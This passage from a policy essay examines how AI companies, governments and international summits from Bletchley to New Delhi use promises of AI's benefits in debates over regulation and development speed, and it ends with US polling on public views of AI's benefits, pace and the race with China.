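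OpenAI expects advanced AI to become a basic utility like electricity or clean water. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) begins with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison supports public spending on access at least as well as it supports fast development. Private companies left most American farms without power because the lines were unprofitable, and connecting them took federal loans from the 1930s onwards.

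Hassabis promises that AI will have perhaps ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, but he uses this promise to argue for caution. He says the race between companies and countries brings the benefits sooner but is outpacing people's understanding of the technology. He proposes a standards body, funded mostly by the industry, that would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary, though Hassabis does not say what would make one necessary.

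Zuckerberg finds it surprising that many AI developers talk so much about doom. He thinks people who consider AI too dangerous to share will concentrate power in a few hands. He says Meta would give everyone superintelligence so that people can keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now.

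Amodei also considers a world with a genius in everyone's pocket, but fears the opposite result in biology. Someone who can make a dangerous virus today is usually highly trained and has a lot to lose. AI could give that skill to people who want to kill but have never been able to. Zuckerberg answers that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much with them. But that record comes from a period when few people had the skill, which Amodei expects to change. The comparison with lawyers also fits this danger poorly, because a court gives both sides equal time and a judge, while a virus can spread before anyone knows to defend against it.

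Meta accepts some checks. It suggests that companies share unfinished models with the government so that officials can find and fix security problems early, but says this wouldn't slow innovation. Its letter also promises local benefits that don't depend on what AI can do. Teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, received $50,000 bonuses from the extra tax revenue generated by a Meta data centre. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reports that the company announced a $1 billion fund for places where it owns and runs data centres. These promises may affect the pace of AI because local opposition can delay construction.

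Zuckerberg says less in the letter about Meta's own interests. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's AI (*Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*). Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the *Keep the Future Human* plan, replied that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment", Fortune (2026) reported. He too promised scientific breakthroughs, but from controllable tools, and called on governments to arrange a pause.

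### What studies of company language have found

Few researchers have studied these promises systematically. De and colleagues studied 75 safety documents from three companies using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem normal. The companies described AI governance mainly in terms of their own internal committees and selective calls for regulation. They presented risk as broad and urgent, and as something to manage through constant monitoring and gradual release. Under this definition of safety, releasing new models is part of the safety work, so a company that held its models back could seem to be neglecting safety.

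De and colleagues also recall that when Sam Altman urged Congress to regulate AI, he said the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks." Companies can evidently promise benefits as easily when asking for regulation as when complaining about it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared what three manifestos say about the future, the social order, the role of science and how much choice people still have. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns of human extinction. Another is from DAIR, a research group concerned with AI's present harms. The third is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Someone who accepts Andreessen's views would see almost no reason to support a safety rule, because he writes that more technology can solve any material problem, treats optimism as a moral duty and dismisses critics as Luddites or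 communists.

Both studies are small. Oldenburg and Papyshev call theirs a snapshot, and none of the three texts they analysed comes from a company that builds frontier models. De and colleagues chose documents about safety, so they were bound to find more about risk than about cures. Both studies also depend on judgement, since one reader may see a selective call for regulation where another sees a company sincerely asking for the rules it thinks will work.

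Neither study measured how the language affected readers. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that such stories can narrow the range of policies governments consider, but they infer this from the texts. They also cite research closer to law-making, Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act. Bakiner found that different groups described AI in conflicting ways and disagreed with lawmakers about how its nature should shape regulation. At that stage, at least, lawmakers had not simply adopted others' descriptions of AI.

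### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have bound the leading AI developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The bill did not limit the speed of development.

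Opponents nevertheless argued that the bill would deprive California of AI's benefits. OpenAI, which wanted federal rules instead, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would threaten the state's economic growth, slow innovation and drive away engineers and entrepreneurs. Meta objected that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with her own AI start-up, wrote in Fortune that it would harm universities and small companies. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for the website warning that China would take the lead.

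These benefits are jobs, tax revenue and open research. They are much more ordinary than the end of most disease, and a governor could lose them within a single term. The claims are also hard to check, since many are companies' predictions of what they themselves would do.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion. It had criticised an early version of the bill, but after Wiener adopted several of its suggestions, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he wasn't certain. Less than two months later, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected AI to end most disease and evidently did not think the bill would hinder that.

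Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security and might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He therefore gave the loss of benefits as a reason for rejecting oversight, though he may have cared more about keeping the companies in the state or about the politicians who opposed the bill.

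A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Amodei supported it and helped keep its burden small, for instance through an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The promise of innovation may have helped make the eventual law milder, though it didn't prevent regulation in California altogether.

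### Federal limits on state laws

Companies that opposed state laws also asked the federal government to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan, including protection for developers from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. OpenAI argued for protecting people's "freedom of intelligence", meaning their freedom to use and benefit from AGI, from both authoritarian governments and layers of laws and bureaucracy. This argument treats a delay in AI's benefits as a loss of rights, so a state that regulates AI appears to take away something its citizens already have.

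That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued in general terms that conflicting state rules would hold back innovation and help China. Amodei, writing in the New York Times, called the ban too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban after Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected that it would endanger state laws protecting specific groups, including children and musicians.

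After the defeat in Congress, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the order, American companies had to be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation to win the AI race. The promised benefit was national dominance, which only one country can have.

### Campaign money and advertisements without AI

Some of the same companies and investors have put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national set of AI rules in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. An allied organisation, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for national rules. By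 February 2026 Meta was preparing to spend about $65 million on state elections. The industry also funded the other side, but with less money. That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him over immigration enforcement, because he had once worked for Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration agency ICE, rather than arguing that his law would delay cures. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's donors, had co-founded Palantir. In Texas, the group's advertisements for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, focused on his support for Trump and did not mention AI.

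People who spend this much on elections usually test their messages first, so their silence about AI's benefits suggests that they didn't expect the subject to win many votes. Or they may have chosen whatever issues mattered most to voters in each primary. Either way, advertisements like these could affect AI policy without persuading anyone that AI is good. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores may decide that sponsoring a safety bill is too risky politically, whatever voters think of AI.

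### Whether the promises serve the speaker

Company leaders say that AI's benefits are real and that people hear too little about them. In *AI is transforming science*, Manyika and Hassabis (2026) write on behalf of Google that AI's effect on research "remains underappreciated" and that its benefits are largely untapped. Amodei made a similar complaint in 2024, although he also worried that AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists". These leaders have a point, since the public sees chatbots far more often than protein research. But Manyika and Hassabis mainly ask for wider access to existing tools for scientists. If lack of access is holding back the benefits, building stronger models faster would not directly address the problem.

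Critics such as De and colleagues suspect that AI companies gain authority by talking about AI's dangers as well as its benefits. Promising to cure cancer makes an executive seem indispensable, and warning of extinction makes an executive seem to be among the few people who understand the problem. Zuckerberg makes the same accusation about his competitors' warnings of danger.

OpenAI has faced the accusation too. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offered ideas for sharing the wealth from superintelligence. The news site The Decoder reported that these included a national wealth fund and new taxes. The company also acknowledged that the gains might concentrate in "firms like OpenAI". Critics still called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Proposals for a new economy cost a company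 very little until a legislature takes them up, whereas a safety law can cost it money as soon as it takes effect.

If critics count both promises and warnings as attempts to gain authority, no company statement could count against their theory. The concessions a company is willing to make are more informative. Anthropic backed laws in California and New York that bind it, and Hassabis proposed a body that could eventually keep Google's own models off the American market. Both are harder to explain as pure self-promotion than a letter opposing SB 1047 is. But a company can still profit from rules it helped write. Hassabis's standards body would designate the leading developers as Frontier Labs, a status he expects to carry "significant prestige".

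## How the AI summits moved from safety to opportunity

Governments also promise benefits from AI, and since 2023 they have often done so together at international summits. Britain named the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. India named the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Its declaration, which 90 countries endorsed, doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". Some people think talk of opportunity pushed aside work on dangerous systems, while others think it brought in countries that the first summits had mostly left out.

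### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted governments to agree that the most capable models could be dangerous, and wanted Britain to lead in testing them. He invited China, against the wishes of some in his party. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the declaration.

The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories were especially concerned about biotechnology and cybersecurity. They set no limits on anyone, but resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, base national policies on it and meet again. The declaration also opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and included a passage on helping developing countries build up their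 own AI. So even at the safety summit, governments gave AI's benefits as the reason to make it safe.

Most of the practical results came alongside the declaration. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead a report on the state of the science. The government had also encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies, as ministers told the UK Parliament. A smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with several companies on testing models before release.

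South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024, partly by video. President Yoon Suk-yeol called for AI that was "safe, innovative, and inclusive" and promised a Korean safety institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. The next day 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement by ministers, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but China signed neither document.

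Companies made more specific promises about dangerous models at the Seoul summit than at any of the other three. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to decide what level of risk from a model would be intolerable and, before the next summit, in France, to publish its plan for staying below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

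The ministers wanted to do something similar for governments. In the statement, they called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks". By the French summit, they hoped to have proposals for common thresholds. A model above a threshold would count as posing severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Governments might agree, for example, that a model crosses the threshold if it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Companies would then no longer be the only ones deciding when a model was too dangerous.

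### Paris and Vance's speech

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi as co-host. Macron presented AI as a force for progress and France as a place to invest in it, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. He announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. Governments, foundations and companies also put $400 million into Current AI, a new body that funds public-interest AI projects.

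Sixty countries, including China, signed the main statement. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that they pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, and promised to widen access to it and make it environmentally sustainable. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. But the statement contained no thresholds for dangerous models.

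US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he predicted a new industrial revolution but said it would never happen if overregulation kept innovators from taking the necessary risks. He said restricting AI's development now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". This is the cost-of-delay argument applied to jobs and industry instead of patients. Vance also promised that AI would raise wages and never replace human beings, and warned countries against depending on technology from authoritarian states.

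Vance was openly dismissive of safety, saying "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would help the public or the company. That is reasonable, since established companies can profit from rules that newcomers struggle to follow. But his examples of harmful regulation were European laws on personal data and online content. Complying with such laws can be expensive, and some small firms have blocked European users instead, but this is little guide to the cost of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

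The United States refused to sign the Paris statement and gave no reasons. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reported widespread speculation that the administration disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity. The British government also refused, saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address hard questions about national security. A spokesperson insisted that Britain was following its own interests, not the United States.

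Not everyone believed the official British explanation. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributed Britain's refusal partly to alignment with the United States. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that Britain might instead be defending the legacy of Bletchley. A writer in the Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had apparently refused for opposite reasons. If the official explanation is even partly true, Britain refused at least in part because the statement contained too little about danger, while the United States refused for reasons that probably had little to do with danger.

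### New Delhi

The summit in India was the first in the Global South and lasted most of a week. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many people hoped it would help middle-sized powers influence AI and stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits. Fortune found the summit strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

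According to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), 90 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, Britain and China, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. They declared that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". To that end, they took note of several new projects, including a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries could copy, and a network of scientific institutions. They avoided obligations, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

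Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) also covered AI companies' voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The companies agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. Both would be useful, especially in a country with as many languages as India. But less than two years earlier, in Seoul, companies had promised not to build a model whose dangers they couldn't control.

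### Counting words in the declarations

A word count gives a rough measure of the change. The table shows how often each word appears per 1,000 words, with the number of uses in brackets. The count covers only the main text of each declaration, not titles, headings, footnotes, annexes or lists of signatories. It includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not related words such as "safe" or "innovative".

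| Word | Bletchley (about 1,135 words) | Seoul leaders (about 682) | New Delhi (about 891) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 0 (0) |
| Safety | 10.6 (12) | 11.7 (8) | 0 (0) |
| Benefit | 1.8 (2) | 2.9 (2) | 4.5 (4) |
| Development | 4.4 (5) | 10.3 (7) | 12.3 (11) |
| Innovation | 1.8 (2) | 4.4 (3) | 3.4 (3) |

The Paris statement falls between those from Seoul and New Delhi in the shift from safety to opportunity. It still mentioned safety, mostly in praise of the earlier summits, but discussed risks only in connection with false information.

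"Risk" was already much rarer by Seoul, while "safety" was as common there as at Bletchley and disappeared only later. The rise in "development" is less meaningful than it looks, because the word has several meanings. Four of its five uses at Bletchley concerned the economic or sustainable development of countries, but only one of the eleven at New Delhi clearly did. The others were about training workers, doing research, or building AI and the new platforms. The counts for "innovation" are too small to show a trend.

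The signatories at New Delhi did write a short section on "secure and trusted" AI, which the count misses. One phrase in it closely resembles the 2023 Bletchley text, in which governments called deepening their understanding of AI's potential risks "especially urgent". In 2026 they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

The counts are better evidence of what governments wanted to emphasise than of how much oversight they were willing to accept. The Bletchley declaration has the most about risk, but it did not restrain any developer. The leaders at Seoul used the word "risk" only four times, yet companies at that summit promised to hold back dangerous models.

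### The longer record of the G7

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has made joint statements about AI since before the summits began. In 2018, at Charlevoix in Canada, its leaders agreed on a common vision for AI that was largely about growth, adoption and public trust. Their emphasis changed in 2023, when the G7, under Japan's presidency, asked developers of advanced AI to find and reduce risks before and after releasing a model. This code of conduct, the Hiroshima Process, came out two days before the Bletchley summit began.

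In 2024 the G7's leaders, meeting in Italy, gave much of their attention to AI's effects on work. In 2025 they met in Canada and issued a statement on AI for prosperity, mostly about helping small businesses and public services use the technology. The Trump administration supported that statement four months after refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement.

The G7 governments focused on growth at first, and they returned to it after their concern with dangerous AI seems to have peaked in 2023. The group's membership stayed the same throughout, so a wish to include developing countries can't be the main reason for its change in focus. That wish may have mattered more at the summits, but something else was also moving governments in the same direction.

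### Whether opportunity displaced safety

People who think the summits strayed from their original purpose usually point to the Paris summit. According to RUSI, safety experts arrived expecting the hosts to respect the process begun at Bletchley, even if priorities changed. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, urged countries not to sign the summit's statement because it considered the text too vague.

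The common thresholds are the best evidence for this view. Governments had set themselves a deadline for agreeing on them, but when it came, they issued a statement about access, work, energy and innovation instead. Nobody had to argue openly against thresholds, because the hosts of a summit with many worthwhile subjects can leave out a difficult one without explaining why.

Some of the safety work continued elsewhere. At Seoul, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so shortly before it began, but some of the others missed the deadline. RUSI's commentary on a possible "safety winter" found progress at the summit's side events and promising risk management rules in early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But a company that writes its own framework sets its own risk thresholds and can change them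 when a rival gets ahead. Common thresholds would have made that harder, and neither the companies' frameworks nor the European code could replace them worldwide.

Much of the Paris statement still dealt with possible harms, though different ones, such as AI's energy use and its effects on workers. Tasioulas welcomed the move away from existential threats because it made room for human rights, sustainability and the future of work. One can think that Bletchley neglected those subjects and still regret that governments dropped the thresholds. The New Delhi declaration then left out many of these other concerns too. It has sections on energy efficiency and skills but doesn't mention human rights or inequality.

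### The harm of missing out on AI

One argument for the New Delhi summit's focus on opportunity is that people can also be harmed by lacking a technology, even though no accident draws attention to the harm. Many safety discussions neglect this. The UN's advisory body on AI made the same point when it warned of "missed uses", cases where people fail to use AI or share its benefits because they are too cautious.

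Software might find 80 of 100 tuberculosis patients at a district hospital that has an X-ray machine but nobody trained to read the images. A regulator who looked only at the software's mistakes would see 20 missed cases. But without the software, perhaps nobody would look at the images, and all 100 patients might go undiagnosed. Waiting for better software could therefore be more dangerous than using what exists. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended using software to read X-rays in tuberculosis screening.

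The argument also applies outside medicine. If farmers, teachers and small companies in rich countries get good AI years before those in poor countries do, poor countries may fall further behind. An official in Kenya or Bangladesh could reasonably find it strange for an international AI summit to spend most of its time on what future models might do when few people in their country can afford today's models.

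But this argument supports spreading AI much more than it supports speeding up frontier development. The hospital needs power, an internet connection and existing software. The signatories at New Delhi made a similar point when they called digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity prerequisites for using AI. People can wait years for something that already exists, as they did for HIV treatment in Africa. Neither a limit on the next frontier model nor a faster race between American companies would make much difference to the hospital's patients.

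Some safety rules could hurt poorer countries, though, because many of their developers rely on open models. If governments agreed to ban the release of open models above a capability threshold, developers in Nairobi might lose more than those in San Francisco, who can afford closed ones. Developing countries therefore have good reason to want a say in setting any such threshold.

They also have reason to want some threshold. A virus made using AI would cross borders, and a country with few hospital beds would probably suffer more from it than a rich one. So someone who cares about people missing out on AI should also want governments to discuss its dangers.

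### Who joined, and what they joined

In 2024 the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none of seven prominent international agreements and initiatives on AI, including the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. The New Delhi declaration drew much broader support, with endorsements from 12 African countries, compared with three at Bletchley. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

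The declaration gained wider participation, but the range of countries that endorsed it also suggests that it demands little. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. Countries in conflict with each other could join because none of them had to accept an inspection or change a law. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the declaration.

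The promise of benefits can't have won the Americans back by itself, because the signatories in Paris had promised benefits too. The Indian text fits Vance's preferences, but it differs from the Paris one in several ways. Besides risk and safety, it leaves out the words "diversity", "inclusive", "sustainable" and "governance", and it adds a promise to respect national sovereignty. Any of these changes could have made it acceptable in Washington. An American signature makes it at least easier to keep the United States at later summits.

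For now, the New Delhi summit shows that governments can build a very broad coalition around AI's benefits. It didn't test whether they can build a coalition for oversight the same way, because nobody asked any of the new members to accept rules they would otherwise have refused, perhaps in return for a share of the benefits.

### Other explanations for the change

Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit and quickly revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This helps to explain Vance's speech and the American refusal to sign, but the change had begun earlier. In May 2024, almost six months before Trump's election, Biden's government signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The declaration made innovation and inclusivity as important as safety and referred to the coming "AI Action Summit" in France.

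European fears of falling behind had begun by November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, when France, Germany and Italy were trying to soften the EU's planned rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European companies such as France's Mistral. French organisers hoped the Paris summit would bring investment to Europe's AI industry, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that Europe seemed to be reconsidering its strict rules. According to DW, Macron told the summit that he also favoured cutting red tape, but he still wanted regulation so that people could trust AI.

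The fear of falling behind is hard to separate from the promise of benefits, as it is in the race against China. But European governments were thinking mostly about who would get the jobs and companies, and less about whether their citizens could use good AI.

The hosts' interests explain much of the rest. Each host had a large say in the agenda and chose subjects it could lead on. Britain had a new safety institute, and South Korea had a large technology industry and planned to set up its own institute. France had Mistral and plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres, which Macron advertised with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". India has a huge population that uses AI and has long wanted to speak for developing countries. A different order of hosts might have produced a different trend, but the G7 followed a similar path, which suggests that the hosts weren't the whole explanation.

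Most likely, competitiveness and the hosts' interests started the change, and the new American government took it further. After two important countries refused to sign in Paris, the Indian hosts had an obvious reason to write something everyone could accept. Promises of benefit gave all these governments a respectable way to describe what they wanted. But there is no good evidence that those promises made any government give up thresholds it would otherwise have adopted.

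### Safety returns, and plans for Geneva

The change was not permanent. On 9 November 2026 Macron, who had hosted the Paris summit, issued an appeal, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories declared a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, but the French safety group CeSIA said that the appeal was too weak. France still had Mistral and still wanted investment, but these commercial interests didn't prevent it from taking up safety again.

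Two weeks later, the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Finland's transport and communications ministry said the main message was that people should govern AI development well and share its benefits more evenly. Its minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The UN's secretary-general wanted countries to have safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

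The next summit in the original series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the research centre CERN, will lead the preparations. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in preliminary events.

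Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the 2027 Geneva summit, said in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) that Switzerland wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the Swiss Federal Council promises in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors won't influence the agenda or the political results. The United Arab Emirates, which is investing heavily in AI, will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

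Safe "use" of AI is a narrower aim than safe development, and neither priority mentions frontier models or thresholds. But the Swiss government chose the priorities in August 2026, before Amodei and others called for a slowdown, and deliberately left room to respond to new developments. The governments that asked in Barbados for control of frontier models could still try to put the Seoul thresholds back on the agenda.

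## What the public believes about AI's benefits and its pace

Most Americans believe AI will help medical research, but few believe the other promises that companies and governments make for it. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 57 percent expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, while only 19 percent expect a positive effect on the economy. The centre commissioned a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. In June and July it asked mostly the same people about six more areas, and it published both sets of answers in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

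| Area | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| Government services | 24% | 31% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% |
| Jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Privacy | 6% | 69% |

The rest expected good and bad effects in equal measure or weren't sure. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists, and that optimism did little to improve people's view of AI as a whole. In the spring, 17 percent thought AI's overall effect on the United States would be positive and 42 percent negative.

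Curing disease is also people's most common hope for AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48 percent put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes. Help for people with disabilities came next, at 36 percent. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but the Annenberg centre, which doesn't sell AI, found similar enthusiasm.

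People are less sure about AI in their own treatment, even if they welcome its use in drug discovery. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On health care, 43 percent thought AI would do more good than harm and 45 percent thought the opposite. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 percent would want a human to read the scan as well, and only 3 percent would rely on the AI alone.

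### Views on the pace

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of adults said that AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 people in late September. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said AI was developing too fast.

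Other polls found even fewer people who think AI is advancing too slowly. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from February, 63 percent said too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Pew is a nonprofit funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. YouGov (2026), polling for The Economist, found 71 percent saying too fast in early May, and 1 percent saying too slowly a few weeks later. Pew's 2 percent may be lower than AP-NORC's 8 percent partly because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds.

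Several pollsters found similar majorities, so the result can't be an accident of one question's wording. It is harder to know what people think is going too fast. Respondents might have in mind chatbots in schools, a nearby data centre or superintelligence, and only the last is clearly about frontier development. Local effects do matter to people. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent between spring and summer, while their expectations of AI's overall effect hardly changed.

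People also give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. A voter who says so may not support a pause, especially after hearing which benefits it might delay.

### Leading China, and what people would give up for it

Polls on the race with China seem to conflict. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. RAND, a research organisation, funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI. Seventy-two percent gave at least a 6, and 37 percent gave a 10. RAND concluded that the public shared the Trump administration's view of AI as a contest that America must win.

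Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, which surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 43 percent considered American leadership in developing AI extremely or very important. That is much lower than RAND's figure from a year earlier, but opinion may not have changed, because the surveys mostly differ in which answers the researchers counted as caring about leadership. Another 34 percent told Pew that leadership was somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 percent. Counting only the people who gave RAND a 9 or a 10 lowers RAND's figure to about 44 percent.

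Change Research, a polling company that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by the company's head of product, Swartz, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that potentially meant ceding the lead to China. Among Republicans, more chose stricter rules than chose keeping the lead. Swartz names no outside client for the poll.

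The same people could easily have given both RAND's answers and these. Suppose everyone in a survey rates the importance of leadership in AI at 7 out of 10 and of safety at 8. They would all count as caring about the lead on RAND's question, but would give it up if forced to choose. Change Research found something similar in its March 2025 survey, where most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, and most also preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive.

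AP-NORC's poll falls between these two designs because it let people rate several government priorities without having to give any up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This ranking matches the choice voters made in Change Research's poll.

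RAND's result is therefore poor evidence that the public supports racing, because the question didn't mention any loss of care. The forced choice is closer to the real dispute, but it is also biased. Respondents had to accept that America might lose the lead under stricter rules, but they weren't told what losing it would involve. Someone who doubts that rules would have this effect can choose them without expecting to give anything up. If respondents had been told that China would gain a lasting military advantage, more of them might have chosen the lead.

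RAND also found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership in it as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, age and education, but were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND took this as a sign that many people want to seize the technology's opportunities, not just to beat China. If that is right, the promise of benefits adds to support for American leadership. But people who know AI well may also work with it or own shares in technology companies, and so have more to gain if American firms win.

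Only 5 percent of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China". This figure is less informative than it looks, because 30 percent weren't sure and a positive effect could mean either that America wins or that the rivalry eases.

### Other countries, and people who build AI

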